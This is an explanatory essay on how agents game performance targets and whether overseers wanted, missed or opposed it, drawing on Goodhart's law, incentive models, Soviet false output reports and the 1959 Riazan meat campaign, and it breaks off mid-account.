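# When organisations game their targets: did the people in charge want it, miss it or oppose it?

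## What it means for an overseer to want, miss or oppose gaming

Gaming means raising a measured result in ways that do not serve the measure's purpose. It happens wherever people judge work by a number, including in factories with output quotas, hospitals with waiting-time limits, schools with test scores to publish and banks that pay staff by the sale. Much of the writing about gaming concerns how to design measures that resist it. A separate question is whether the people who set the number welcomed the gaming, failed to notice it, or forbade it but were disobeyed. The remedy depends on the answer, since a better audit helps someone who could not see the gaming but is of little use to someone who preferred not to know about it.

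In 1902, the French colonial authorities in Hanoi feared that rats breeding in the city's new sewers would spread plague. Sewer workers refused to hunt the rats and went on strike, so the city offered anyone a few cents for each rat tail they brought to a police station. The city assumed that each tail meant one rat fewer in Hanoi, so hundreds of thousands of rats seemed to have died. After three months, as the historian Michael Vann told Franceschini in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, officials discovered that residents were farming rats and cutting off their tails before letting them go to breed, while smugglers brought more in from all over the surrounding region of Tonkin.

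An *overseer* is the person or body that sets a target and judges others by it, here the colonial authorities. The *agent* is the person, unit or AI system whose results the overseer judges, here anyone selling tails. A *target* is a required value of some measure, with a reward or penalty attached. A bounty is slightly different because it pays for each item and requires no particular total, but it gives the agent the same kind of reason to act. A *proxy* is a measure that stands in for something harder to measure, as tails did for the number of live rats.

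Gaming a target does not require lying. In the 1990s the US Passport Office set a limit on how long anyone should stand in line, and its field offices reported that they met it. Business of Government's *Can performance measures create undesired behaviors?* (2019) describes how staff at the New York office turned a visitor away at the entrance because he had no appointment. This is one man's anecdote, but it illustrates gaming within the rules, because the queue really was short.

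### The main forms

The most common form of gaming is probably neglect of whatever the target leaves out. A factory that must produce a given tonnage lets quality fall, and a clinic with a target for new patients postpones appointments for existing ones. Bevan and Hood (2006) call this output distortion in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, a study of targets in the English health service. They count it among three problems that scholars had already documented in Soviet planning.

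Another is crowding at a threshold, where results bunch at the fixed value required for a reward. An agent just below that value has a strong reason to improve, while an agent well above it has a reason to let performance slip back. An agent with excellent results and a few failures can also fare worse than a mediocre one that consistently meets the required value.

The *ratchet effect* arises when good results now raise the target later. In *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, Weitzman (1980) described basing future targets on current performance as an almost universal feature of economic planning. He analysed how an enterprise weighs a bigger reward today against a harder target tomorrow. A prudent manager therefore holds back. Bevan and Hood cite the economist Alec Nove's remark that a wise Soviet director would exceed the plan by 5 per cent but never by 25.

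However, a rising target does not prove that anyone is holding back. *The Ratchet Effect* (Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2024) used nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019 to study senior managers and executives. The managers' targets rose after a good year, but they rated the new targets as easier to meet, the opposite of what the ratchet effect predicts. This pattern was stronger where long-term promises were more credible, so the ratchet effect may depend on whether agents trust the overseer not to exploit what it learns from a good year.

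Overseers also face a trade-off between threshold and ratchet effects. Setting one target for everybody avoids punishing last year's best performers but encourages units to cluster around that target. Basing each unit's target on its own past record reduces the clustering but strengthens the ratchet effect. Hood (2006), in *Gaming in targetworld*, used documents and interviews with senior officials to identify all three classic Soviet forms of gaming in the targets that Tony Blair's government set for British public services from 1998.

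Neglect, crowding and holding back can all leave an accurate record, but false reporting usually requires an agent to hide something from somebody, whether the agent invents figures or stretches an ambiguous definition until the figures meet the target. Finding out who it was hidden from helps to assign responsibility.

### Why pressure on a measure spoils it

The best-known statement of the general problem comes from Charles Goodhart, a British economist. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each tended to choose the measure of money that had kept the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the worst breakdowns affected the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year Goodhart remarked that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure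 is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), his short account of the episode, he describes the remark as a throwaway line based on limited observation. Many people now know it in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's shorter version, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

Goodhart's law describes how statistical relationships fail, but it doesn't specify who is responsible. In the monetary case, the relationships could have failed without anyone cheating. Goodhart acknowledged that the oil shock and the property boom and bust of those years would have weakened them to some extent anyway.

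*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives an exact mechanism for the neglect of unmeasured work. In one of its examples, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores divides effort between basic skills, which the test covers, and things like curiosity and creative thinking, which it does not. If an hour of either takes the same effort, any positive bonus for scores leads the teacher to put all the effort into basic skills, because the untested work earns no bonus. A flat wage removes this incentive. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a bonus, and a teacher on a flat wage is willing to divide that work as the school asks.

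They prove that if a building contractor's job is worthless without the unmeasured part of the work, such as care and attention to detail, the best contract of the kind they study is a fixed wage with no bonus. This holds even if the contractor does not mind risk.

Where the tasks compete less completely, some incentive pay survives. For an agent who is indifferent to risk, and who does at least some of both tasks, their formula for the best rate of pay on the measured task reduces to

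α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values to the overseer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is how much harder effort on one task makes further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how much harder the unmeasured task gets as the agent does more of it. If both tasks are worth 1 and C₁₂/C₂₂ is one half, the best rate falls from 1 to 0.5. If teaching basic skills makes the other kind of teaching easier, C₁₂ is negative and the school should pay more for test results than they are worth alone. So the critics of performance pay are right only under certain conditions, chiefly that the tasks compete for the agent's time and that the neglected one matters.

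An overseer who knows that paying heavily for a measured task can lead people to neglect other work, and does it anyway, has accepted some of that neglect. Another overseer might write the same contract without having thought about this, so we can't tell from the contract alone whether an overseer accepted the neglect or didn't foresee it.

### Three attitudes and five tests

An overseer *wanted* the gaming if it knew of the practice, or avoided knowing, and preferred keeping the results to stopping it. This ranges from open encouragement to quietly deciding that intervening was not worth the trouble. Goodhart noted that authorities in his own field who have set a target may hold back when they see the regulated party manipulating the outcome, so that they can claim a "success". Bevan and Hood describe a "Nelson's eye" game, named after the admiral who is said to have put his telescope to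 his blind eye, in which a government does not look for evidence that might spoil its reported results.

An overseer *missed* the gaming if it would have objected had it known, but its measures and checks did not show what was going on. According to Vann, the Hanoi authorities missed the gaming because they paid for rat tails believing that the rats were dying.

An overseer *opposed* the gaming if it forbade the practice and tried to stop it, but agents did it anyway and hid it. *The Fundamental Problem of Command* (Harrison, 2003), a paper on the Soviet economy, starts from such a case, in which a superior gives an order and advances the resources to carry it out, and the subordinate is tempted to shirk or steal. A written prohibition alone is weak evidence of opposition, because an overseer can forbid a practice and still reward it.

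An overseer's attitude is hard to observe, so it has to be inferred from conduct. The table gives five tests that help, with the answers that would point towards each category.

| Test | Wanted | Missed | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the overseer know? | It knew, or took care not to | It believed the figures | It knew of the risk and had banned the practice |
| What did it do with warnings? | Ignored them, or punished those who gave them | Received few, or misread them | Investigated and acted |
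| Did a cheap check go unused? | Yes, even after someone proposed it | Perhaps, because nobody thought of it | No; checks ran and agents evaded them |
| From whom did agents hide the practice? | From outsiders, not from the overseer | From the overseer, or from nobody because nobody asked | From the overseer, with some effort |
| What changed after exposure? | Little, beyond a few dismissals | The measure, the target or the checks | Enforcement of the existing ban |

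None of these tests is decisive. Knowledge is difficult to prove without internal documents or testimony. Agents sometimes hide a practice from an overseer who would rather not know about it, which looks like defiance to outsiders but is closer to a favour. Conduct after exposure is perhaps the easiest to misread, because an overseer who was happy with the gaming has every reason to act shocked once it becomes public. Changing the target or the pay attached to it is more telling than dismissing junior staff.

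An overseer that leaves a cheap check unused may not want to know about gaming, or may have overlooked the check. In Hanoi, the city could have paid for whole rat carcasses instead of tails. That would have stopped people from releasing tailless rats to breed, but not from farming rats for slaughter or smuggling them in. An overseer could miss a partial remedy like this through haste. A wish not to know is a more likely explanation when the check was obvious, would have worked, and somebody had already suggested it.

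### Different answers at different levels

Most organisations have several levels of overseers, and everyone between the top and the bottom is both an overseer and an agent. A plant manager judges the foremen and answers to a ministry. If the ministry judges the manager by the plant's total output, a foreman's inflated figure helps the manager too. Bevan and Hood, citing earlier studies, report that this was usual in Soviet industry, where the bodies supervising enterprises depended on the same indicators as the enterprises did, and so knowingly overlooked gaming or encouraged it.

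A manager can thus want a practice that the ministry misses and a state inspectorate opposes, so a single verdict on "the organisation" would hide these differences. The fourth test is the most useful for finding where attitudes change, because concealment tends to begin at the first level that would object. If clerks and their manager discuss false entries openly but prepare books that hide them from the regional office, attitudes probably change between the manager and that office. The other tests are needed to establish whether the regional office was deceived or merely incurious.

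### A small model of the incentives

A simple model, made up for illustration and fitted to no data, makes these incentives more precise. An agent chooses an amount of real effort, *e*, and an amount of gaming, *g*. The overseer sees only the sum of the two and pays *b* for each unit of it. Both activities cost the agent something, and *k* measures how easily gaming comes, whether because the records are easy to alter or because the agent has few scruples. Audits detect gaming with probability *p* and carry a penalty of *F* per unit. The agent maximises

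b(e + g) − e²/2 − g²/(2k) − pFg

Setting the derivative with respect to *e* to zero gives e = b. Doing the same for *g* gives g = k(b − pF) if *b* exceeds *pF*; otherwise the agent does not game. The results below use k = 0.5.

| Pay and audits | Real effort | Gaming | What the overseer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1, no audits | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| b = 1, pF = 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| b = 0.8, pF = 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

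Without audits, a third of the reported result is false. Audits cut the report from 1.5 to 1.1 while the agent does as much real work as before, so a genuine improvement looks like a decline in performance to anyone who sees only the totals. The last row combines the same audits with weaker incentive pay, which eliminates gaming but also reduces real effort by a fifth. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a similar trade-off in a note. When agents can manipulate a measure, the best incentives balance the waste from manipulation against the real work they induce. Some gaming may therefore persist even when an overseer fully understands the situation and dislikes it.

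Suppose the overseer gains *w* from each unit of gaming, perhaps because it can pass the inflated figure to its own superiors, and loses *h* because the real purpose suffers or a scandal may follow. Its net gain from gaming is (w − h)g. Audits leave real effort at *b*, so they affect the overseer only by reducing *g*. Each unit added to *pF* removes *k* units of gaming, as long as any remains, and is worth k(h − w) to the overseer before the cost of the audits. This is positive only if *h* exceeds *w*, so an overseer whose *w* is larger than its *h* will decline audits even if they are free.

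A ministry with h = 0.6 and w = 0.2 loses 0.2 when gaming is 0.5. The audits in the second row would reduce that loss to 0.04, so they are worth up to 0.16 to the ministry. If the plant manager below it has the reverse values, because the manager's bonus depends on the plant's total, the same audits would leave the manager 0.16 worse off. The ministry should therefore not expect much from the audits if it relies on the manager to carry them out.

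The three attitudes have rough counterparts here. Where *w* exceeds *h*, the overseer wants the gaming. Where *h* is larger but the overseer wrongly believes that *k* is close to zero, it sees no reason to audit and misses the gaming. An overseer that opposes gaming does audit, but still ends up with something like the 0.1 in the second row. A fourth overseer fits less neatly: it knows about the gaming and is harmed on balance, but finds that audits cost more than they save. By the definition above, it counts as having wanted the gaming, though only in the weakest sense. The test of the cheap check exists largely to find out whether cost is the real reason such an overseer doesn't audit.

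Two extensions show how gaming spreads and grows. An agent who will not cheat has a *k* of zero and reports 1.0, while a colleague who does the same work reports 1.5. If the overseer promotes by rank, the colleague is promoted first. Bevan and Hood compare the result to Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good, because honest staff learn that they lose out by not gaming, and some of them start. The ratchet adds pressure over time. If each year's target is last year's report plus 10 per cent, an agent who reported 1.5 on real work of 1 must report 1.65 the next year and about 1.82 the year after. If real work stays the same, the false part grows from 0.5 to 0.65 and then to about 0.82.

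### Four outcomes behind one good result

The overseer in the model cannot tell a report of 1.5 that contains 0.5 of gaming from one by an unusually hard-working agent who did not game at all. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, make the corresponding point about real targets. When reported performance meets the target, neither the government nor the public can tell which of four things has happened:

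1. All is well, and performance is as desired everywhere, including where nobody measures it.
2. Performance is as desired where someone measures it, but at the cost of unacceptably poor performance elsewhere.
3. The reported figures look fine, but what people did to reach them went against the purpose of the target.
4. The agent missed the target and concealed the failure, through ambiguous reporting or outright invention.

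Telling these kinds of gaming apart takes evidence from outside the reporting system, and each kind needs different evidence. An independent count, or a survey of the people who received the service, can expose invented figures. Neither will reveal neglect, because the reported figures are correct. To find neglect, an investigator has to measure something the target left out. Cases like the New York passport queue may need a visit in person.

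Even then the investigator has learned only what the agents did. The evidence of whether an overseer wanted the gaming, missed it or opposed it comes from memos, ignored complaints and the testimony of people with reasons to distort the truth. That evidence tends to become public only after a scandal has led to an inquiry.

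## False output reports in Soviet factories and farms, 1943 to 1962

The Soviet Union ran almost its whole economy on targets. The Politburo, the small committee at the head of the Communist Party, set the priorities. Planners turned these into quotas for each ministry and region, and the ministries and local authorities divided the quotas among factories, farms and offices. A factory usually had to produce goods worth a given number of rubles at fixed plan prices, while a farm had to deliver a given weight or volume of food. For most officials and managers, pay and reputation depended on how output compared with the plan.

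The bonus rule made the step from 99 to 100 per cent of the plan worth far more than any other percentage point. Joseph Berliner, an American economist who interviewed Soviet émigrés, found that a director whose factory fell one point short of its monthly quota lost a bonus of 20 to 50 per cent of basic salary, and in individual cases up to 200 per cent. For a director on 1,000 rubles a month, reporting 100 per cent instead of 99 was usually worth 200 to 500 rubles. *Forging Success* (Harrison 2010) cites Berliner's figures to explain why most of a manager's other aims came down to fulfilling the plan. The rest of the management team shared the gains, which gave them a reason to keep quiet about false reports.

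Managers had much less reason to claim more than 100 per cent of the plan, because of the ratchet effect. In 16 fraud investigations that recorded the manager's false claim, the lowest claim was exactly 100 per cent and the median was 100.9 per cent.

### Gaming through the choice of unit

Managers could often meet a quota without reporting false figures, by making whatever suited the unit of measurement. Glass is a well-documented example. In the early 1930s planners set glass output by weight, which simplified planning because they also measured the raw materials that way. The plants made thick, heavy sheets, and glass ran short. In April 1934 the government issued a special resolution that switched window glass to square metres, after which the sheets apparently became thinner and thinner. Nutter, Borenstein and Kaufman (1962), in *The Product Mix*, put the average thickness at about 2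 millimetres and report that roughly a third of the flat glass sent to building sites arrived broken. Careless handling also broke some of the sheets, and trouble with a new manufacturing process had helped to make the earlier glass thick.

A more famous story is about a nail factory that made only tiny nails when its target was set by number and only huge ones when it was set by weight. The economist Alec Nove told it in 1956, and Nutter, Borenstein and Kaufman (1962), in *The Data*, call it "classic, if apocryphal". The satirical magazine *Krokodil* had already printed a cartoon of a factory's whole output as one gigantic nail hanging from a crane. In 1957 an American magazine placed the factory in a city on the Volga, but the story and the cartoon were already circulating, so the location may be an embellishment.

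Official complaints are more reliable, and they suggest that entire ministries were doing what the glass plants had done. In 1955 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, listed ministries that had exceeded their total plans but failed to make the particular goods the economy needed. The ministry of ferrous metallurgy had beaten its 1954 plan for rolled metal by 173,000 tons, but fell short by 155,000 tons on special steel sections and 85,000 tons on rolled wire.

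Setting the plan in rubles didn't solve the problem either. For more than twenty years planners valued industrial output at what they called the unchanged prices of 1926/27, partly to keep producers from choosing their own. Producers responded by inflating the plan prices of new products. According to *Prices, Planners, and Producers* (Harrison 1998), the fixed-price system limited this practice but didn't end it, and the authorities abolished the system in 1950 but soon brought it back with a new base year.

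The leadership appears to have missed this kind of gaming when it chose each unit, and to have objected once shortages made the results obvious. It changed the measure for glass, as we would expect under the fifth test if it had missed the gaming. But it kept the bonus for hitting the target, so managers had the same reason to exploit the next unit.

### Pripiski and the archives

*Pripiski*, literally "add-ons", were fictional goods that managers included in their reports of plan fulfilment. Reporting them was a crime, because state plans had the force of law and a false report counted as deceiving the state. Managers also tended to need an accomplice, because a customer who needed the goods to meet its own quota would notice immediately if they failed to arrive.

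While the Soviet archives remained closed, Western scholars relied on a censored press and on émigrés, who had mostly held junior posts and often had only second-hand knowledge of events. Their informants broadly agreed that small exaggerations were common and that large ones were rare because they were dangerous. Berliner's interviewees said managers often counted some of the following month's output early but rarely risked "taking a figure out of the air". The CIA's *Management and Working Conditions at Plant 659, Sverdlowsk* describes similar practices at an electrical machinery plant around 1950, where staff touched up the reports but stopped short of "out-and-out lies".

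Harrison tested this picture against two sets of once-secret records. The first came from trials that followed a government decree of July 1946 ordering a struggle against pripiski. Courts around the country held 160 of these trials between October 1946 and June 1947, and the justice ministries sent Moscow short summaries of 59 of them. The second set came from the party control commission, which investigated misconduct by party members. Most managers belonged to the party. The commission's files for 1943 to 1962 contain 101 cases of alleged plan fraud, and investigators considered 88 of them proven.

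These frauds were much larger than the interviews had suggested. They averaged 25 per cent of the plan in the trials and 22 per cent in the party cases, although the records give a percentage for only ten trials and 29 party cases. The average loss to the state was about 124,000 rubles in the trials and nearly 1.7 million in the party investigations, at a time when a public employee earned between 570 and 1,000 rubles a month. A few very large cases raised these averages, and the median losses were 20,000 and 329,000 rubles.

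The files probably also overrepresent serious cases. The Russian republic summarised only about a quarter of its 121 trials, and nobody knows how the control commission chose which complaints to pursue. Harrison's evidence therefore shows that some managers invented a large part of their output, often for months at a time, but it doesn't show that the typical factory overstated its output by a quarter.

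### Four types of fraud

Harrison divides the party cases into types by how the manager covered a shortfall and who else had to cooperate. Some cases involved more than one type, and 31 had too little detail to classify.

| Type | What the manager did | Whose silence mattered most | Party cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-insurance | Met the quota by using hidden workers, land or equipment | The manager's own staff | 5 |
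| Coinsurance | Reported output early and made it later | The customer | 21 |
| Simple fraud | Reported shoddy, unfinished or imaginary goods | Anyone who might inspect them | 15 |
| Joint venture | Arranged fictitious or circular sales with the buyer | The buyer and, often, local officials | 23 |

In self-insurance, unlike the other methods, the output was real but the manager lied about the inputs. One cotton farm in Uzbekistan, for example, planted undeclared land, which raised its reported yield. All five cases came to light because an insider complained about something else, such as corruption or nepotism, so there may be few cases only because the method usually escaped detection.

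Tank factory no. 255 in Chelyabinsk, in the Urals, practised coinsurance in 1943. On 31 August it told Moscow that it had completed the August plan, but it did not finish until 15 September. That left too little time for September's tanks, and on 30 September it still had 44 per cent of the month's quota to make. The provincial party secretary knew this but did not expose the factory, and told the director to catch up by 5 October. On 2 October the factory reported 100.3 per cent for September, though it did not reach the quota until 15 October. On 6 October the minister for the tank industry congratulated the director on winning third prize in a national competition between factories. The workers knew they had not earned the prize and began to grumble, which Harrison thinks probably exposed the scheme.

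The factory did eventually make the tanks, so its report was false about when they were made. In cases of simple fraud, no later output made up the shortfall. In the last days of 1960, again in Chelyabinsk, city leaders accepted 36 apartment blocks as complete although they lacked floors, plaster, water or heating, and some had no roof. The year before, the city executive had illegally cut its own construction plan, failed to complete even the reduced plan properly, and shared out a million-ruble bonus for meeting it. Residents protested and the press took up the story, but the provincial party defended the people responsible.

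Nearly all joint frauds were rural. In the autumn of 1960 the western provinces of Ukraine owed the industrial east 607,000 tons of potatoes and were 147,000 tons short. On 1 November the Ukrainian government decided that the provinces could cover the gap with storage certificates, promises to ship the potatoes in spring. Eleven days later the leaders of Ovruch ward met the local farm managers and issued receipts for 2,000 tons. The state procurement office paid the farms 340 rubles a ton, or 680,000 rubles. A farm that failed to deliver would have to buy back the missing potatoes at the retail price of 700 rubles a ton.

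By spring the farms no longer had the potatoes, so they paid the office 1.4 million rubles. On paper, the farms had sold 2,000 tons to the state, the office had bought and resold them at the normal margin, and both had fulfilled their plans. The farms had lost 720,000 rubles, and the workers of eastern Ukraine never received the potatoes. The Ukrainian government may have sincerely expected the potatoes to arrive, but it accepted promises as deliveries, which allowed the ward to report success months before anyone could check.

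Another kind of joint venture sold the same goods to the state twice. In December 1958, officials in Krasnyi Kholm, a ward north-west of Moscow, were short of their dairy quota. They told a dozen farm managers to pool their cash and send people to buy dairy products from shops and depots in Moscow, Leningrad and nearby towns. The farms then sold the butter back to the state at a loss. The operation yielded only a ton and a half, but a similar but far larger scheme with meat led to the Riazan affair of 1961.

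These schemes needed more than twelve participants on average, compared with five or fewer for the other types. The investigators' reports gave no figure for private gains from joint ventures, so Harrison concludes that the participants were mostly protecting their careers and their district's reputation.

### A severe law, rarely used

The 1946 decree called pripiski a "criminal, anti-state practice" and criticised prosecutors and judges for being lenient with offenders. Between October 1946 and January 1947, prosecutors charged 249 people and the courts convicted 242. Most went to prison, and four received death sentences. When courts gave suspended sentences or forced labour at the offender's usual workplace, the authorities in Moscow appealed for harsher sentences. This episode alone suggests that the leadership opposed the practice.

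The campaign against false output reports (pripiski) was tiny by Soviet standards. Prosecutors in the Russian republic never brought more than about 40 cases a month. A drive against bribery that began in the same year led to more than 5,000 sentences during 1947, and in 1948 the courts jailed over 300,000 people for six years or more under a new law on theft of state property. In June 1947 the Russian justice minister asked to stop sending monthly reports on pripiski because there were hardly any new cases, and none concerned an offence committed since the decree. The later party cases make it much more likely that officials had stopped looking for pripiski than that the decree had ended the practice within a year.

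The trials also concentrated on managers and their staff. Only nine of the 163 defendants were local party or government officials, whereas such officials and their ministry counterparts made up about a fifth of the people party investigators found to be involved. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the two sets contain different cases. Harrison's statistical analysis of the sentences gives some further support. Each doubling of a province's distance from Moscow added about seven months to the average sentence, perhaps because people nearer the capital had better connections. Courts did punish collusion, adding about five months on average for each additional defendant.

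Party investigators were far more forgiving, even though their cases involved larger losses. Four out of five cases ended in a transfer to another post or a milder penalty, such as a reprimand. Prosecution was considered in only about one case in seven. Harrison found no relationship between the penalty and the size or type of the fraud or the number of people involved. A manager who was almost certain to lose a bonus by reporting honestly would often have chosen to lie, given these odds of punishment.

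### Why so many checks found so little

Until 1957 each factory sent its figures to two levels of the statistical service and to its superiors in the ministry. These bodies passed the figures on to one another and to the party, the government and the planners. Nutter and colleagues count five sets of organisations that could compare the totals at almost every level. But all their numbers came from the factory, and none of them directly checked its original count. The statistical offices had ten to fifteen days to process each round of reports. As late as 1953, only 3 or 4 per cent of their staff had electrical adding or computing machines.

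The railways could have checked shipments, but they generally did not weigh freight independently, even though sample surveys indicated that shippers overstated its weight significantly. The railways' own results depended on how much they carried, so overstated weights suited them too, although weighing freight otherwise looks like the easy, unused check of the third test. Customers could have complained about missing or defective goods, but in an economy of shortages most preferred to stay on good terms with their suppliers. Inside the factory, the chief accountant and the party secretary often shared in the rewards for fulfilling the plan.

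Harrison describes the monitoring as intrusive but ineffective, and suggests it may have made matters worse. Experiments have found that close monitoring deters cheating but weakens people's own inclination to be honest. If inspectors catch few offenders and superiors forgive most of those, monitoring weakens honesty without deterring cheating. Harrison also points to the strength of the bonuses, citing a 2009 survey of companies by PricewaterhouseCoopers. Accounting fraud had affected 6.6 per cent of firms whose senior executives received no performance pay, and 15.5 per cent of firms where performance pay made up more than half of their pay. Companies that pay this way may differ in other respects, so the survey is only weak evidence about Soviet factories.

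The leadership's other source of information was ordinary citizens, who wrote to the party and the newspapers in huge numbers. Harrison (2009), in *Whistleblower or Troublemaker?*, describes a pensioner named Nikolaenko who complained about the management of a collective farm in Denau, in southern Uzbekistan. The farm's managers ploughed up his orchard and garden. The police arrested him in 1958 on an invented charge of planning murders, and when the court rejected the evidence, the prosecutor sent him to a psychiatric clinic. The doctors found nothing wrong with him. In 1959 an investigator from the party control commission came from Moscow and upheld his complaints.

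The investigator also discovered that local leaders had left more than ten thousand acres of cotton out of their reports in both 1956 and 1957. This raised the reported yield per acre above Moscow's target and won them the title of hero of socialist labour. Moscow had already received anonymous letters about the fraud and passed them down to the district party committee. The district committee passed them to the regional committee, which filed them away. The regional committee's own secretary had helped to arrange the fraud.

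By the second test, that is a bad way to treat a warning. The cause may still have been overload more than a wish not to know, since the control commission was receiving over 10,000 petitions a year and could investigate only about 1,000. Potential complainants would have drawn the same lesson either way. Harrison cites Nicholas Lampert's study of 70 Soviet whistle-blowing cases reported in the national press between 1979 and 1983. Of the 80 people accused, 64 suffered some penalty, but so did 39 of the 66 who had complained. Complainants whose cases never reached a national newspaper may well have fared worse.

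### How much fraud went undetected

Fewer than a hundred proven cases in twenty years is very few for a country with tens of thousands of enterprises. Harrison infers that the files hold only a small fraction of the actual cases, because they include so few small frauds. He compares them with surveys of scientists, in which about 2 per cent admit to fabricating data and 34 per cent to lesser malpractice, making minor offences 17 times as common as major ones.

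Invented totals make his calculation easier to follow. Suppose Soviet managers committed 1,000 major frauds and 17,000 minor ones, and a third of the major frauds, about 333, reached the files. If minor frauds made up one in twenty of the cases on file, there would be about 18 of them in the files, or roughly one in a thousand of the minor frauds committed.

The figure of one in a thousand deserves little weight. The ratio of 17 to 1 comes from scientists admitting to their own misconduct, the one-third is a supposition, and Harrison chose the line between major and minor fraud himself. A simpler explanation for the shortage of small cases is that local party committees dealt with most complaints, and Moscow probably picked out the striking ones. A small fraud could be missing from the central files because a local official had already found it and issued a reprimand. Widespread petty fraud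 remains likely, since the émigrés described it independently.

Harrison makes a second inference from the number of people accused in each case. He finds fewer groups of three to five than expected, and suggests that groups of this size were best at avoiding detection because they had enough members to cover for one another but few enough to trust one another. Such groups were hardly scarce in the party files, where they made up 34 of the 86 cases. The group sizes he lists for the trials add up to 48 cases instead of 59, so it is hard to say how scarce groups of three to five were there.

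### What each level wanted

Local party and government leaders wanted the gaming, at least in the cases that reached the files, because their careers depended on whether the factories and farms in their territory met their plans. In Chelyabinsk the provincial secretary helped a factory hide its shortfall, and in Ovruch and Krasnyi Kholm officials called the meetings at which the fraud began. Managers did not need to hide these schemes from the local party, only from the levels above it.

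The ministries are harder to judge. Their officials account for only seven of the 454 people implicated in the party cases, which could mean that few were involved or that they were protected. The minister who congratulated factory no. 255 seems to have believed its report and missed the fraud. He also had little reason to question the figure, because it made his ministry look good.

The statisticians came closest of the central bodies to opposing false reports consistently. Nutter and colleagues quote the economist Gregory Grossman, who concluded from Soviet publications that the central statistical authorities were "gravely concerned" about distorted output figures. These authorities needed accurate data to do their work, but they depended on local offices that sometimes colluded with the enterprises.

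Harrison argues that false reports were often better for the top leaders than the alternatives. Experienced managers were scarce, and leaders could not easily tell whether someone had broken the rules out of loyalty or for personal gain. When a quota was impossible, the best remedy was to lower it, but that meant admitting a mistake. If the leaders would not lower it, a false report spared them embarrassment and everyone else the strain of trying to meet the quota regardless of the consequences.

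This explains the leniency well, but Harrison infers the motive from how the authorities behaved and cites no leader who expressed it. The shortage of managers and protection by local officials could each have produced the same leniency. The 1946 decree condemned such indulgence. In 1961 the control commission admitted that it had received warnings about pripiski in agriculture but had not put them together or told the party's central committee. That suggests the leaders did not know the full extent of the fraud, although they had known for at least fifteen years that the practice existed.

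The leadership therefore opposed pripiski during its short campaigns and tolerated them the rest of the time. Like the overseer in the earlier model who loses from gaming but would lose more by stopping it, the leadership counts as having wanted pripiski only in the weakest sense. It could have made them less damaging to stop by setting quotas that managers were able to meet.

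## The Riazan meat campaign of 1959

Riazan is a farming region south-east of Moscow. In December 1959 its leaders announced that it had delivered 150,000 tons of meat to the state that year, three times its plan, and newspapers across the country celebrated. Its own farms had produced about 60,000 tons. A year later the fraud shook the Soviet leadership, and the investigation left an unusually full record of who had known, from district offices up to the party leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

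### A pledge doubled within days

Khrushchev wanted the Soviet Union to catch up with the United States in milk, butter and especially meat, which meant tripling meat output. He needed a region to show that this was possible. He chose Riazan partly because it had apparently tripled its milk yields between 1953 and 1958 under Aleksei Larionov, its party first secretary since 1948. According to Gorlizki's *Scandal in Riazan* (2013), officials had padded the milk figures too.

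The plan for 1959 required 51,000 tons of meat, slightly more than the 48,400 tons delivered in 1958. On 30 December 1958 the regional party conference pledged 75,000 tons. A few days later Vladimir Mylarshchikov, who headed the central committee's farm department for the Russian republic, arrived from Moscow and asked for 150,000, apparently in Khrushchev's name. Larionov agreed, and *Pravda* printed the new pledge on its front page on 9 January.

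Historians differ on how willingly Larionov made the pledge. Kometchikov (2022), in *Тульское «рязанское дело»*, a study of neighbouring Tula, holds that Mylarshchikov imposed the figure on him. Sushkov (2003), in *К вопросу об ответственности членов высшего руководства СССР*, a study of the top leadership's responsibility for the affair, stresses Larionov's ambition. After ten years in charge of an undistinguished region, he was due for a move and unlikely to be promoted. Khrushchev made the pledge hard to abandon. He had the newspapers publish it although some officials doubted it, and in February he travelled to Riazan to award the region the Order of Lenin for meat it had not yet produced.

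### Where the other 90,000 tons came from

The campaign soon fell behind. The region completed its first 51,000 tons almost two months late, and on 1 October it was still 25,000 tons short of the second. Then 26,300 tons came in within ten days. For the third plan Larionov set up a "meat commission" under a regional party secretary, V. P. Zenin, which took livestock from farms and private households. One official recalled the commission telephoning district secretaries at eleven at night to demand 600 tons by nine the next morning. Farms gave up young cattle they needed to rebuild their herds.

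There were still not enough animals. Investigators later worked out roughly what the 150,000 tons consisted of.

| Part of the reported total | Tons |
|---|---|
| Meat from the region's own farms | about 60,000 |
| Meat and cattle bought from households and other regions | 39,500 |
| Underweight cattle counted but left on farms to fatten | 31,200 |
| Receipts for meat that never moved | 16,800 |

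These figures are estimates, and Gorlizki thinks the last one is too low. The first exceeded the original plan by nearly a fifth, so without the pledge Larionov could have reported a modest success, though part of it came from depleting the herds.

Farms could legally buy meat, and their agents toured neighbouring regions and even Moscow's shops to do so. They spent 237 million rubles, or about 6,000 rubles a ton, without adding anything to the country's food supply. A government resolution of August 1959 allowed farms to have underweight cattle weighed for the plan and then keep them until they were heavier, but officials in Riazan counted some of these animals twice and recorded others that did not exist.

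The false receipts carried the most risk because they were plainly fraudulent. Regions could sell half of any meat above the plan to local people through cooperative shops. In Riazan the cooperatives sold it back to the farms instead, and the farms delivered it to the state again as new meat. Often there was no meat and only paperwork changed hands. The larger the false surplus, the more "local sales" the region could recycle in this way.

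### Warnings that went back to the accused

Complaints began to reach Moscow in the early spring of 1959, many of them anonymous. In March and April inspectors from the agriculture ministry found deception at eleven state farms. Officials also noticed that the meat plant had issued a great many receipts on a single day, so they asked the chairman of one collective farm about his farm's receipt. He said that the farm had delivered no meat and that he did not know where the receipt came from.

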